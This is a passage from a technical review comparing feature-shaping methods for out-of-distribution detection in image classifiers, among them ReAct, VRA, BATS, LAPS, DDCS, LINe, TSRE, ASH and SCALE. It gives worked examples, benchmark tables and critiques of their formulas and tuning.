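VRA's advantage over ReAct comes mostly from Textures, and VRA does slightly worse on SUN and Places. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ReAct left energy's average FPR95 almost unchanged at 26.5%, while VRA reduced it to 17.7%. The difference was larger on VGG-16, an older convolutional network without batch normalization. ReAct raised energy's average there from 54.3% to 67.8%, while VRA lowered it to 33.0%.

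These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that typical values are the reliable ones. Xu and colleagues chose VRA's lower threshold from between the 50th and 70th percentiles of ID values, so VRA sets at least half of all ID values to zero, even though such values are typical of ID data. BATS instead raises some low values.

To see how much better a shaping function could do, Xu and colleagues also computed g* from histograms of all the ID and OOD data. The average FPR95 on ImageNet fell to 3.5%. This detector isn't usable in practice because g* was computed from the same OOD images used to test it, and the histograms may partly fit quirks of those images. When they estimated the histograms from a random 1% of the data, the average was still only 13.1%, about half of VRA's. The original features evidently contain much more information about whether an image is OOD than the energy score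 extracts, with or without clipping.

One weakness of the objective is that it ignores the classifier's weights. Raising a feature's ID mean helps if its weight for the predicted class is positive, but lowers the logit if that weight is negative.

### A shaping function from ID data alone

In *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) take the weights into account. They multiply each feature by a factor θ that depends on the feature's value, and look for the factors that best separate ID from OOD images by their largest logit.

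They first divide the range of feature values into 100 intervals of equal width. For each image, they add up how much the features in each interval contribute to the largest logit. In the earlier worked example, the OOD input's feature of 4.0 contributed 6 to its largest logit of 6.15. A factor of 0.4 for the interval containing 4.0 would reduce this contribution to 2.4.

Let a be the list of average contributions per interval on ID data, and b the same list for OOD data. Zhao and colleagues choose the factors θ to maximize

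θ · (a − b), with the length of θ fixed at √100 = 10

The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The length of θ must be fixed because multiplying all factors by a large number would widen the gap without separating the images any better. The best θ is then proportional to a − b.

The method assumes that the same class keeps the largest logit after shaping. This was false for 6.8% of ImageNet training images with ResNet-50, and for 2.8% on average across eight networks. Allowing the class to change made almost no difference to the results.

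With iNaturalist as the OOD data, the best factors for ResNet-50 dampen high values and favor middle ones, as VRA's do, but they make low values negative instead of zero. Zhao and colleagues traced the negative values to the weights. Features below 0.5 often have negative weights for the predicted class, and these weights are more strongly negative on ID images, so reversing the sign of these features raises the largest logit more for ID images. High features tend to have larger weights on ID images, which should make them useful, but OOD images have more of them.

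A real detector doesn't know b, so Zhao and colleagues set θ proportional to a alone. They argue that difficult OOD data have average contributions in nearly the same proportions as ID data, while easy OOD data have small contributions overall. If b is a scaled-down copy of a, then a − b has the same direction as a, and omitting b doesn't change θ because its length is fixed.

This formula supports a version of the typicality idea. Very high values are rare in ID data, so their interval contributes little to the average ID logit and receives a small factor. The method can discount extreme values without OOD data only because it assumes that b is roughly proportional to a.

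The assumption held well on seven of eight OOD datasets, where using the real b changed the AUROC by less than 0.4 points. On ImageNet-O, however, leaving b out lowered the AUROC from 70.2% to 59.3%. The shortcut failed there because the OOD contributions were almost as large as the ID ones, with a length ratio of 0.91. Most of a therefore cancels in a − b, and even a small difference in direction between a and b can turn the result well away from a. The angle between a − b and a, calculated from the published figures, is about 50 degrees for ImageNet-O and about 12 degrees for iNaturalist.

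Across eight networks trained on ImageNet, the method had an average AUROC of 83.2%, compared with 81.3% for ReAct and 74.4% for plain energy. Its main advantage was consistency across different kinds of network. But on CIFAR-10, its version for the energy score raised the average FPR95 from 36.0% to 41.9%. The function is optimal for the chosen objective, a difference between averages, but optimizing that difference need not give the best ranking of individual images.

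### Later theory

VRA's function depends on the OOD density, while Zhao and colleagues tried to remove the OOD data from the problem. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead asked how the best shape changes with the assumed OOD distribution. They replace the original feature Z with a random feature Z′ and minimize

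−D(Z′) + α[I(Z; Z′) − βI(Z′; Y)]

D(Z′) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ID and OOD distributions of Z′, summed in both directions. It measures how different the whole distributions are, not just their means. I is mutual information, the amount of information one variable gives about another, and Y indicates whether the input is ID or OOD. The bracket, known as the information bottleneck, favors a feature that keeps little of Z except what helps to identify OOD inputs. The weight α sets the strength of this compression.

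To solve the problem, Mondal and colleagues assume that the channels are independent and share one distribution, and that ID features are normally distributed. They then try three OOD distributions:

- **Normal:** The best function rises for small values and falls for large ones. With stronger compression, it becomes flat at the top, as in ReAct.
- **Laplace, which has heavier tails:** The function sets small values to zero, rises in the middle and then flattens or falls, much like VRA.
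- **A variant of the inverse Gaussian, concentrated where ID values are rare:** The shape is similar to the Laplace case.

In this theory, a ceiling on feature values is a good choice when the features should be strongly compressed. To find out when that is the case, Mondal and colleagues added different amounts of noise to ImageNet images and treated the noisy images as OOD data. The best function compressed the features more strongly as the noise increased.

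The randomness in every solution they computed follows from how they measure compression, though they take it as a sign that random features are better. In their worked example with normal distributions, I(Z; Z′) grows without limit as the noise in Z′ shrinks to zero, so the objective rules out a noise-free function however well it detects. The detector they built uses only the average of the random feature, and that average is an ordinary shaping function.

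This detector, PLF, consists of three straight segments with seven adjustable parameters. On the eight OOD datasets that Zhao and colleagues used, the average FPR95 was:

| Network | Energy | ReAct | VRA | Zhao and colleagues | PLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 61.0% | 42.3% | 38.0% | 39.8% | 35.8% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 61.4% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 51.8% | 47.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.0% | 73.8% | 98.4% | 69.5% | 67.7% |

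On OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test, PLF had an average AUROC of 89.0%, compared with 87.8% for VRA, 87.2% for ReAct and 84.0% for energy. It ranked among the top three detectors on all four OpenOOD benchmarks, although on CIFAR-100 it scored less than half a point higher than energy.

These results show that the family of functions is useful, but they are weaker evidence for the theory. ReAct and VRA are special cases of PLF, so a good search over PLF's seven parameters should find values that perform at least as well as either method on the tuning data, whether or not the theory is correct. The theory also covers only the feature, not the score computed from it.

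*Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that when a method multiplies all features by a growing factor, the largest logit makes up a growing share of the energy score. This supports theories, such as that of Zhao and colleagues, that analyze the largest logit and then apply the result to energy. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026), which applies these detectors to radio transmitter identification, suggests that current theories could also account for correlations between channels.

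### Which explanation fits the results?

The BATS analysis does not predict the gains BATS achieved. If ID features were normally distributed, clipping with λ = 3 would change only 0.3% of their values and barely change their variance. Yet with this setting, BATS reduced the average FPR95 of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 from 37.0% to 30.0%. Either the ID features have much heavier tails than a normal distribution, or the gain comes from how clipping changes OOD features. The range used for MobileNet-v2 is much narrower and would exclude 69% of normally distributed ID values, so it can hardly separate typical values from rare ones.

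ReAct's explanation, that OOD features have a longer upper tail, fits better because it can account for both the large gains on iNaturalist and the losses on Tiny ImageNet with a WideResNet. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues also supports it. Discarding only the top and bottom 0.1% of feature values gave a very large improvement over plain energy on ResNet-50, so a few extreme values must cause much of the problem.

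High values are still useful evidence, though. When Zhao and colleagues limited their function to values between the 10th and 90th percentiles, FPR95 was 57.5%, not far below the 61.0% of plain energy. ReAct, which caps the top tenth of values instead of removing them, had an FPR95 of 42.3% on the same data. Knowing that a feature is high seems to help, while its exact size seems to make the energy score less reliable.

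A longer upper tail cannot explain why VRA does so much better than ReAct on Textures, since the two methods differ mainly in how they treat low values. The ratio of OOD to ID density can explain both effects. Mondal and colleagues found that ResNet-50's ID features resemble the positive half of a normal distribution and its OOD features the positive half of a Laplace distribution, a case where their theory favors VRA's shape. On ViT-B/16, both looked normal with different variances, and VRA did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 35.7%. These results give the theory some support, but the comparison used VRA's ImageNet thresholds of 0.5 and 1.0 on every network, so poorly chosen thresholds could have caused much of the failure on ViT-B/16.

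The density ratio explains more because it takes the OOD distribution as an input, but this also means a user cannot use it to predict which shape will work on unknown data. Theories that assume a distribution can contradict each other. The theory behind SCALE, a method that enlarges all of an image's features by a common factor, assumes that ID features have a higher mean than OOD features and the same variance. Under that assumption, a ceiling would lower the ID mean more than the OOD mean, which is the opposite of what Sun and colleagues derive. SCALE also relies on the mean divided by the standard deviation being higher for ID features, but Guglielmo and Masana found that it is higher for OOD features in some combinations of network and data.

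## Should every channel be treated alike?

BATS gives each channel its own mean and standard deviation but uses the same λ for all of them. If every channel followed a bell curve, BATS would clip the same share of values in each, about 21% with λ = 1.25.

However, channels differ in how useful they are. In *Discriminability-Driven Channel Selection for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2024) individually tested eight random channels from the penultimate layer of a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 as OOD detectors. Some worked much better than others. Overlapping teams at Shandong University have proposed three methods that account for these differences. LAPS adjusts the width of each channel's range, DDCS drops some channels, and TSRE adjusts the width and position of the range.

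### LAPS: pulling each range toward a global one

He, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Channel-Aware Typical Features for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that with a fixed λ, some channels lose too many typical values while others keep too many abnormal ones. LAPS compares each channel's μ and σ with the global mean μ̄ and standard deviation σ̄ of all channels, and sets the two ends of the range separately. Gao, He and colleagues (2025), in *TSRE*, give the formulas as

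upper end = μ + λ₁σ, where λ₁ = λ + m(μ̄ − μ) + n(σ̄ − σ)

lower end = μ − λ₂σ, where λ₂ = λ − m(μ̄ − μ) + n(σ̄ − σ)

The user chooses m and n, which control how strongly the global values count. Suppose μ̄ and σ̄ are both 0.6, λ is 1, and m and n are both 0.5. Two channels then change as follows:

| Channel | μ | σ | Range in BATS | Range in LAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.10 to 0.70 | −0.08 to 0.80 |
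| Strong | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.10 to 1.70 | 0.06 to 1.50 |

The lower and upper limits of both channels have moved toward the global range of 0 to 1.2. The two upper limits are now closer together, so LAPS lies between BATS and ReAct. If the values were normally distributed, LAPS would cap 11% of them in the weak channel and 23% in the strong one, while BATS would cap 16% in both.

This compromise works better than either extreme. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50, the average FPR95 was 32.68% for ReAct, 30.16% for BATS and 23.68% for LAPS. (The BATS figure comes from a rerun; Zhu and colleagues originally reported 27.11%.) But LAPS has two more settings to tune than BATS.

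The formulas set a channel's range using only its mean μ and spread σ, so two channels with the same μ and σ get the same range even if only one separates ID from OOD images.

As with BATS, the lower end rarely matters in a ResNet. It could matter more in networks with negative features, where *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that OOD features had heavier tails than ID features.

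### DDCS: dropping channels that do not separate the classes

DDCS assumes that a channel that distinguishes the training classes well will also help to detect OOD inputs. It works in five steps:

1. Clip each feature to μ ± λσ, as in BATS, and then apply a single ceiling to all channels, as in ReAct. Yuan and colleagues intend this clipping to be mild.
2. For each class, average the clipped features of its training images. This gives each channel one number per class.
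3. Score each channel by J = aS − (1 − a)V. Here V is the variance of the channel's class averages, S is the average cosine similarity between them, and a is a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Keep the K channels with the lowest J, and set the others to zero for every input.
5. Compute the energy score from the remaining features.

A low J is supposed to mean that the class averages are dissimilar and far apart, but the formula for S can't distinguish between positive averages. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which for two positive numbers x and y is xy/(xy), or always 1. The features of ResNet and DenseNet cannot be negative, so S equals 1 for every channel whose class averages are all above zero. DDCS would then rank channels by variance alone, and the value of a would not affect the ranking.

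Yet Yuan and colleagues found that detection on CIFAR-10 was best when a was between 0.22 and 0.38. If a matters, either many class averages are exactly zero or the code computes something other than the printed formula. A likely alternative is the score in *Not All Features Matter* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which has the same form and was used to select channels in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. There, each class's whole feature vector is scaled to length 1, so the cosine similarity of two classes is the sum of their channel-by-channel products. Each channel's S is then the average product of its class averages, which varies between channels.

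With products, S equals the square of the channel's mean minus V/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. The score then penalizes channels that are strongly active for all classes. The next table compares the two versions for three channels and three classes, with a = 0.3:

| Channel | Class averages | V | J with cosine | J with products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 1.4 | 0.320 | 0.076 | −0.164 |
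| 2 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.007 | 0.295 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.003 |

If K is 2, the cosine version drops channel 3, which is almost inactive and hardly affects the score. The version with products drops channel 2, which can contribute a lot. DDscore.py in Yuan and colleagues' published code computes this score, so anyone reimplementing DDCS should check which version the script uses.

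Channel 2 also shows a weakness in the assumption behind DDCS. The channel barely distinguishes the three training classes, but it would be an excellent detector if OOD images typically produced a value of 0.1 in it. Yuan and colleagues support their assumption with results from CIDER, a training method where better separation of the ID classes went along with better OOD detection. Those results are for whole networks, and the same relationship may not hold for single channels.

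### What DDCS gains from selection

DDCS had the lowest average FPR95 in each of the comparisons that Yuan and colleagues ran:

| Network and ID data | Energy | BATS | LINe | DDCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 26.55% | 21.13% | 14.75% | 13.57% |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 68.45% | 54.30% | 35.67% | 32.83% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 58.41% | 27.11% | 20.69% | 19.36% |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 62.39% | 53.11% | – | 22.61% |

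LINe is an earlier method that selects channels separately for each class. DDCS also lowered the FPR95 of maximum softmax probability on ResNet-50 from 66.95% to 43.20%, compared with 53.89% for BATS. But with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, DDCS had an FPR95 of 87.11% on Places365 scenes, worse than the 79.20% of plain energy.

On CIFAR-10, clipping seems more important than the channel selection that the method is named after. The two clips in step 1, one to a range for each channel and one to a common ceiling, reduced the average FPR95 from 26.55% to 14.70%. Dropping channels as well reduced it only a little further, to 13.57%. Dropping channels without clipping reduced it to 23.65%.

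Selection seems to have mattered much more on MobileNet-V2. For this network, Yuan and colleagues replaced the two clips with LHAct, another method that limits both high and low features. LHAct alone had an average FPR95 of 40.91%, and adding DDCS lowered it by 18 points. The best K was 1,050 out of 1,280 channels, so DDCS dropped only 18% of them.

*Discriminability-Driven Spatial-Channel Selection with Gradient Norm for Drone Signal OOD Detection* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to radio signals from drones. It also measures similarity and variance between classes, but uses them to weight features by channel and position.

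### LINe: a different selection for each class

A channel that responds to stripes is useful for recognizing zebras but mostly irrelevant for teapots. DDCS has to keep or drop that channel for all inputs. *LINe* (Ahn, Park and Kim, 2023) instead chooses a separate set of channels for each class.

They measure a channel's contribution to a class as the absolute value of its feature times the gradient of the network's output with respect to that feature. This approximates the Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much each player contributes to a joint result. If the output is the class's logit, the contribution is the absolute value of the feature times its weight. For example, a feature of 1.2 with a weight of 0.5 contributes 0.6.

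Ahn and colleagues average these contributions over all training images of the class. At test time, the network first predicts a class for the input. LINe then keeps the channels that contribute most to that class and sets the rest to zero. It also removes the less important weights from the final layer and caps all features at the same maximum value.

They explain the ceiling by the number of active channels, not by typical values. They found that ID images activate most channels of the penultimate layer, while OOD images activate fewer. A low ceiling makes all strongly active channels count about equally, so the score is closer to a count of the class's important features that are present.

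On ImageNet with ResNet-50, clipping alone gave an average FPR95 of 35.40%. Adding selection of features by class reduced this to 26.88%, adding selection of weights by class reduced it to 23.19%, and adding both reduced it to 20.70%.

Ahn and colleagues also measured how many channels are important to many classes. On ImageNet, only 1.7% of channels were among the 10% most important for more than a fifth of the classes, compared with 24.6% on CIFAR-10. This small overlap on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, favors choosing channels by class.

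Yuan and colleagues object that LINe takes a lot of computation, and that an OOD image doesn't belong to the class whose channels LINe selects for it. But this mismatch may be why the method works. If the network mistakes a striped curtain for a zebra, LINe keeps the features that zebras normally have, and the curtain lacks most of them. *Classifier-head Informed Feature Masking and Prototype-based Logit Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) avoids the heavy computation by selecting features for each class using only the final layer's weights and no training images. Combined with an adjustment to the logits, this approach had better results than LINe.

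Yuan and colleagues' ImageNet table overstates the advantage of DDCS over LINe on iNaturalist and Textures because it lists three of LINe's results under the wrong datasets. They report that DDCS lowers FPR95 by 10.89 points on iNaturalist and 10.14 points on Textures. Compared with the LINe figures that Ahn and colleagues published, the improvements are 0.63 and 4.14 points, and DDCS is slightly worse on Places, at 28.78% against 28.52%. The error does not affect the averages.

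More recent detectors adapt to the individual image in other ways. Like *Catalyst*, *DAVIS* (2026) uses each channel's grid before the network averages it. It adds the channel's maximum and variance across the image to the features.

### Are the channels normally distributed?

A range of μ ± λσ is centered on the mean, which suits a symmetric distribution. But if a channel has a long tail of high values, its mean is pulled above the most common values. The range then extends too far upward and may cut off common low values. Gao and colleagues plotted real feature values against the normal distribution that LAPS assumes, and found that many channels were clearly skewed.

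The bell-shaped histograms that Zhu and colleagues presented for BATS don't necessarily contradict this, because they show features *before* ReLU. ReLU makes even a normal distribution lopsided. If the distribution is centered on zero, its skewness rises from 0 to about 1.6. (Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, measured in standard deviations.) Averaging each channel's grid afterwards reduces the skew but may not remove it. Mondal and colleagues also found that ResNet-50's ID features resemble the positive half of a normal distribution, which implies a right skew.

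The evidence therefore supports Gao and colleagues for the features that reach the final layer. It is less of a problem for a method that clips before ReLU, which is another reason the placement of the clip in BATS matters.

### TSRE: changing the width and position of the range

TSRE combines ideas from LAPS and DDCS with a correction for skewness. It sets each channel's multiplier to

λₖ = λ + ωDₖ(μ̄ − μₖ + σ̄ − σₖ) + Aₖ

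where k is the channel. Dₖ measures how well the channel separates the classes, using the same formula as J in DDCS, so a lower value is better. Aₖ is the channel's activity, the average size of its class averages. TSRE sets Aₖ to zero for the least active channels. The setting ω controls how strongly the middle term counts.

The range then runs from μₖ − λₖσₖ − sₖ to μₖ + λₖσₖ − sₖ, where sₖ is the skewness of the channel's class averages. A channel with a long upper tail has a positive sₖ, so the range shifts down toward the more common values.

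Channel 1 in the DDCS example has class averages of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.4, so its mean is 0.6, its standard deviation across classes is 0.57 and its skewness is 0.71. With μ̄ = σ̄ = 0.5, λ = 1, a = 0.3 and the paper's ω of 21, the middle term is −0.26 and the activity is 0.6, so λₖ is 1.34. The range is −0.16 to 1.36 before the shift and −0.86 to 0.65 after it. For an average image of the third class, TSRE therefore reduces the channel's value from 1.4 to 0.65, less than half the original.

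The printed formulas have several problems:

- **Similarity:** The cosine term in Dₖ is constant for positive class averages, as in DDCS. In DDCS the constant does not affect the ranking, but here it multiplies the difference between the channel and the global values. Much of the middle term is therefore just an adjustment like the one in LAPS.
- **Discriminability:** Gao and colleagues intend channels that separate the classes well to have wider ranges. Those channels have a low Dₖ, and a low positive Dₖ widens the range only if the bracket is negative, meaning that the channel's mean and spread together exceed the global values. Otherwise it narrows the range.
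- **Class averages:** The skewness of class averages can be very different from the skewness of single images. Channel 2's averages of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 have a skewness of zero. But suppose that in every class, three images in four have half the class average and the fourth has two and a half times as much. The skewness over single images is then about 1.2, and TSRE would not correct for it.
- **Units:** Skewness has no units, but TSRE subtracts it from a feature value. Doubling all features and halving the final layer's weights would leave the logits unchanged and double every mean and standard deviation. The shift would stay the same, so it would be only half as large relative to the features. Multiplying the skewness by σₖ would fix this.

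The last problem could have a large effect. If a channel is active for just one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, its class averages have a skewness of about 31.6, while 90% of ResNet-50's features are below 1.00. The shift would push the whole range far below zero, and the channel would be clipped to the same negative number for every image. It would then carry no information, even though it identifies its class perfectly.

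Real channels are rarely so extreme. The code may also scale the shift, possibly using θ, a setting that the paper lists but doesn't include in any of its equations.

Another way to deal with skewness would be to set the ends of the range at percentiles of the channel's training values, which follow the shape of the distribution without assuming one. *COMBOOD* (2026) instead records the highest and lowest values entering each activation layer and applies a power transform, fitted on training data, that makes their distribution more symmetric.

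### TSRE's results

Despite these problems, TSRE had the best average in all four of Gao and colleagues' main comparisons. With ResNet-50 and ImageNet, they measured these FPR95 values:

| OOD data | Energy | BATS | LAPS | TSRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72% | 24.98% | 12.72% | 11.19% |
| SUN | 59.26% | 25.68% | 15.81% | 14.36% |
| Places | 64.92% | 37.34% | 24.71% | 23.52% |
| Textures | 53.72% | 32.62% | 41.49% | 34.34% |
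| Average | 58.41% | 30.16% | 23.68% | 20.85% |

LAPS performs much better than BATS except on Textures, where it is 9 points worse. TSRE recovers most of that loss, and this recovery accounts for more than half of its average gain over LAPS.

The averages for the other networks were:

| Network and ID data | Energy | BATS | LAPS | TSRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 58.59% | 41.90% | 29.05% | 26.29% |
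| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 62.39% | 53.11% | 34.99% | 27.60% |
| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 60.74% | 57.48% | 56.17% | 52.05% |

BATS did better than TSRE on Textures with all four networks except MobileNet-V2. On that network, TSRE reduced the average FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability from 73.51% to 46.79%, while LAPS reduced it to 55.18%.

Gao and colleagues removed the parts of TSRE one at a time on MobileNet-V2. The average FPR95 rose from 27.60% to 29.01% without activity, 32.35% without the skewness step and 33.76% without discriminability. Removing all three gave 34.99%, which is the result for LAPS. All three parts seem to help, but LAPS already provides most of the improvement over plain energy.

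The skewness step adds 4.75 points, but this gain might come from lower ceilings rather than from correcting the range for skewness. Subtracting a positive number lowers a channel's ceiling, which might help whatever the channel's shape. A better test would compare TSRE with a version that lowers every ceiling by the average amount that the skewness step does.

The tables also leave out DDCS and LINe, although Gao and colleagues took their measure of discriminability from DDCS. The DDCS and LINe papers report averages of 19.36% and 20.70% on ResNet-50, both slightly better than TSRE's 20.85%. On MobileNet-V2, DDCS had 22.61%, 5 points better than TSRE. The figures for plain energy are identical in the papers, which suggests the test conditions were very similar. TSRE's claim to be the state of the art is therefore not true on ImageNet.

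The DDCS and TSRE papers both print the energy score with a minus sign but accept an input as ID when the score is high. Since ID inputs usually have larger logits, this rule would accept the wrong inputs, and an AUROC of 95% would become 5%. The reported results imply that the experiments used the right sign. A correct implementation of the printed equations needs the minus sign removed.

### How were the extra settings chosen?

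BATS has one setting, λ. LAPS has three, LINe has three (a ceiling and two pruning percentages), DDCS has four, and TSRE has at least five. A method with more settings can be tuned more closely to the test data, so it matters how the values were chosen.

LINe is the clearest example of how sensitive pruning can be to the percentages chosen. Ahn and colleagues tried 25 combinations of its two pruning percentages on ImageNet and measured the average FPR95 of each on the OOD test sets. The best combination had 20.70%, which they report as their main result. The other 24 ranged from 24.36% to 33.69%, and the two closest to the best combination had 25.41% and 28.43%. A minimum this isolated may not carry over to new OOD data. The best percentages also differed widely between datasets. Both were 10% on ImageNet and 90% on CIFAR-10.

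Yuan and colleagues likewise show which values of a and K give the best average results on OOD datasets. For TSRE, Gao and colleagues report that ω = 21, θ = 1 and a cutoff at the 5th percentile of activity gave the best FPR95 and AUROC, and measuring either metric requires OOD data. If they used the four test sets to tune these settings, TSRE's results are somewhat optimistic. The gap of nearly 3 points between TSRE and LAPS on ResNet-50 is small enough for tuning to matter, but the 7-point gap on MobileNet-V2 is harder to explain by tuning.

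Tuning on separate OOD data, as in OpenOOD v1.5, or on random noise, as for ReAct, would make the comparison fairer. Guglielmo and Masana avoid tuning altogether with a method that has no settings. They report that it matches or beats other feature-changing methods even when those use their best settings, so the additional settings may not be worth having.

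## Is it better to clip, prune, rescale or replace feature values?

No operation is best on every network. Rescaling works best on ResNet-50 but fails on many newer networks, whose features can be negative. Clipping and replacing values work much better on those networks.

The table below applies six operations to the feature vector (0.4, 4.0, 0.6, 1.0). Four of them compare each feature with a percentile of the same image's features, here the 50th, so 4.0 and 1.0 count as large. Q is the sum of all features, 6.0, and Qₚ is the sum of the large ones, 5.0. Their ratio r = Q/Qₚ is 1.2, and exp(r) is 3.32.

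| Method | New value of a feature a | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | min(a, c), here with c = 1.5 | 0.4, 1.5, 0.6, 1.0 |
| ASH-P | a if large, otherwise 0 | 0, 4.0, 0, 1.0 |
| ASH-B | Q divided by the number of large features if large, otherwise 0 | 0, 3.0, 0, 3.0 |
| ASH-S | a × exp(r) if large, otherwise 0 | 0, 13.3, 0, 3.3 |
| SCALE | a × exp(r) | 1.3, 13.3, 2.0, 3.3 |
| RAS | The average value at the same rank in ID images, here 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.5, 2.0, 0.8, 1.2 |

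### ASH: removing the small features

ASH, short for activation shaping, does nearly the opposite of ReAct. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set the smallest features of an image to zero, often 90% of them. ASH-P leaves the remaining features alone, ASH-B gives them all the same value, and ASH-S enlarges them. The average FPR95 was:

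| Network and ID data | Energy | ReAct | ASH-P | ASH-B | ASH-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 58.41% | 31.43% | 50.32% | 22.73% | 22.80% |
| MobileNet-v2, ImageNet | 62.39% | 45.02% | 57.15% | 35.66% | 38.67% |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 26.55% | 26.45% | 23.45% | 20.23% | 15.05% |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 68.45% | 62.27% | 64.53% | 48.73% | 41.40% |

Enlarging the largest features (ASH-S) worked better on average than capping them (ReAct). With ResNet-50, most of the advantage came from Textures, where ASH-S had an FPR95 of 11.93% and ReAct had 47.30%, but ReAct was 4 to 6 points better on SUN and Places.

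The success of ASH-B suggests that the exact sizes of the large features matter little. Djurisic and colleagues then replaced the features left after pruning with random numbers between 0 and 10. With 65% of the features removed, the average FPR95 on ImageNet was 45.37%, well below plain energy's. With 90% removed, it was 59.35%, slightly worse than energy's. Much of the useful information evidently lies in which channels are most active.

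ASH also needs no typical range, because it sets a separate threshold for each image by ranking that image's features. When Djurisic and colleagues took the threshold for ASH-S from the training data instead, detection was worse at every level of pruning.

Pruning lowers accuracy. ResNet-50 classified 76.13% of ImageNet images correctly with all its features, 74.98% with 90% of them removed, and 64.98% with 99% removed.

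### SCALE: keeping every feature

In *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) investigated why ASH works and concluded that its enlargement of feature values helps but its pruning hurts. Their method, SCALE, therefore multiplies all features by exp(r) and removes none.

The ratio r measures how evenly an image's features are spread. The example vector has one dominant feature, so its r is 1.2. The vector (1.0, 2.0, 1.2, 1.8) has the same sum, but its two largest features add up to 3.8. Its r is 1.58, and SCALE multiplies it by 4.85 instead of 3.32. So if ID images have more evenly spread features than OOD images, SCALE raises the ID logits more. Pruning instead reduces the even vector's sum more, by 37% compared with 17% for the uneven one.

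Scaling also preserves accuracy, because multiplying every feature by the same positive number doesn't change how the classes rank, as long as the final layer's biases are zero or too small to affect the ranking.

Xu, Chen and colleagues used r in training as well. Their method, ISH, fine-tunes a network and gives more weight to images with a high r. They report AUROC gains on ImageNet-1K of 1.85 points for near-OOD data and 0.74 points for far-OOD data.

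### The condition behind SCALE

Xu, Chen and colleagues assume in their proof that features follow a normal distribution with negative values set to zero. If the ratio of mean to standard deviation, μ/σ, is higher for ID features than for OOD features, then r is higher for ID images at suitable percentiles.

If μ/σ is 1 for ID features and 0.5 for OOD features, and SCALE uses the 85th percentile, the largest 15% of features make up 35% of the ID total and 44% of the OOD total. The ratio r is then 2.83 for ID images and 2.27 for OOD images, so SCALE multiplies ID features by 16.9 and OOD features by 9.6.

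Under these assumptions, the result holds at every percentile whose threshold is above zero. If μ/σ is instead lower for ID features, r is lower for ID images at all those percentiles.

The evidence for the normal distribution is modest. Xu, Chen and colleagues ran a chi-square test on each image and averaged the p-values, which gave 0.296 for ImageNet and 0.083 for iNaturalist. An average above 0.05 means only that the test often failed to reject the normal distribution, but they take it as support for the assumption.

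Their explanation of why very high percentiles work badly is also flawed. They attribute the decline to a factor in the proof that, in their plot, falls beyond about the 95th percentile. But under the printed formula, this factor keeps rising, from 2.06 at the 95th percentile to 2.67 at the 99th. They also suggest, more plausibly, that r becomes unreliable when it depends on very few features, since the top 1% of 2,048 features is only about 20.

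Guglielmo and Masana checked the condition on the four main OpenOOD setups and found that it failed in three. The exception appears to be ImageNet with ResNet-50, the combination that Xu, Chen and colleagues analyzed. Where the condition fails, r tends to be lower for ID images at most percentiles, so SCALE should make detection worse.

SCALE lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 90.00% for plain energy to 85.18%, but raised it from 80.15% to 81.29% on CIFAR-100 and from 87.51% to 90.29% on ImageNet-200. The condition therefore does not reliably predict whether SCALE helps. This may be because the sign of the difference in r varied with the percentile, which users tune. Under the normal model the sign cannot change, so real features must depart from that model.

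The claim that pruning hurts is also too strong. In Djurisic and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, removing 60% of the features improved the energy score's performance. Guglielmo and Masana also found that the pruning method ASH-P beat energy on ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 85.44% against 84.03%. The argument against pruning relies on a logit being proportional to the sum of the features, but a logit also depends on the features' weights. Zhao and colleagues found that small features often have negative weights for the predicted class. Removing those features can therefore raise an ID image's largest logit.

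### Why scaling fails with negative features

SCALE requires non-negative features, so that Q is at least as large as Qₚ and r is at least 1. Otherwise, positive and negative features cancel in the sum. For the vector (3, 1, −1, −2), Q is 1 and the two largest entries add up to 4, so r is 0.25. Changing the last two entries to −2 and −3 makes Q equal to −1 and r equal to −0.25. The factor exp(r) is then 0.78, so SCALE shrinks the vector instead of enlarging it, and r no longer measures how evenly the features are spread.

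On ViT-B/16, Guglielmo and Masana measured an AUROC of 72.35% for plain energy, 68.64% for SCALE and 22.68% for ASH-S, which is far below chance.

Both failures have been attributed to r, but ASH-P doesn't use r and had an AUROC of only 22.32%. Pruning must therefore cause most of the damage from ASH-S. Keeping only the largest values discards the strongly negative features, which can be just as informative as the strongly positive ones.

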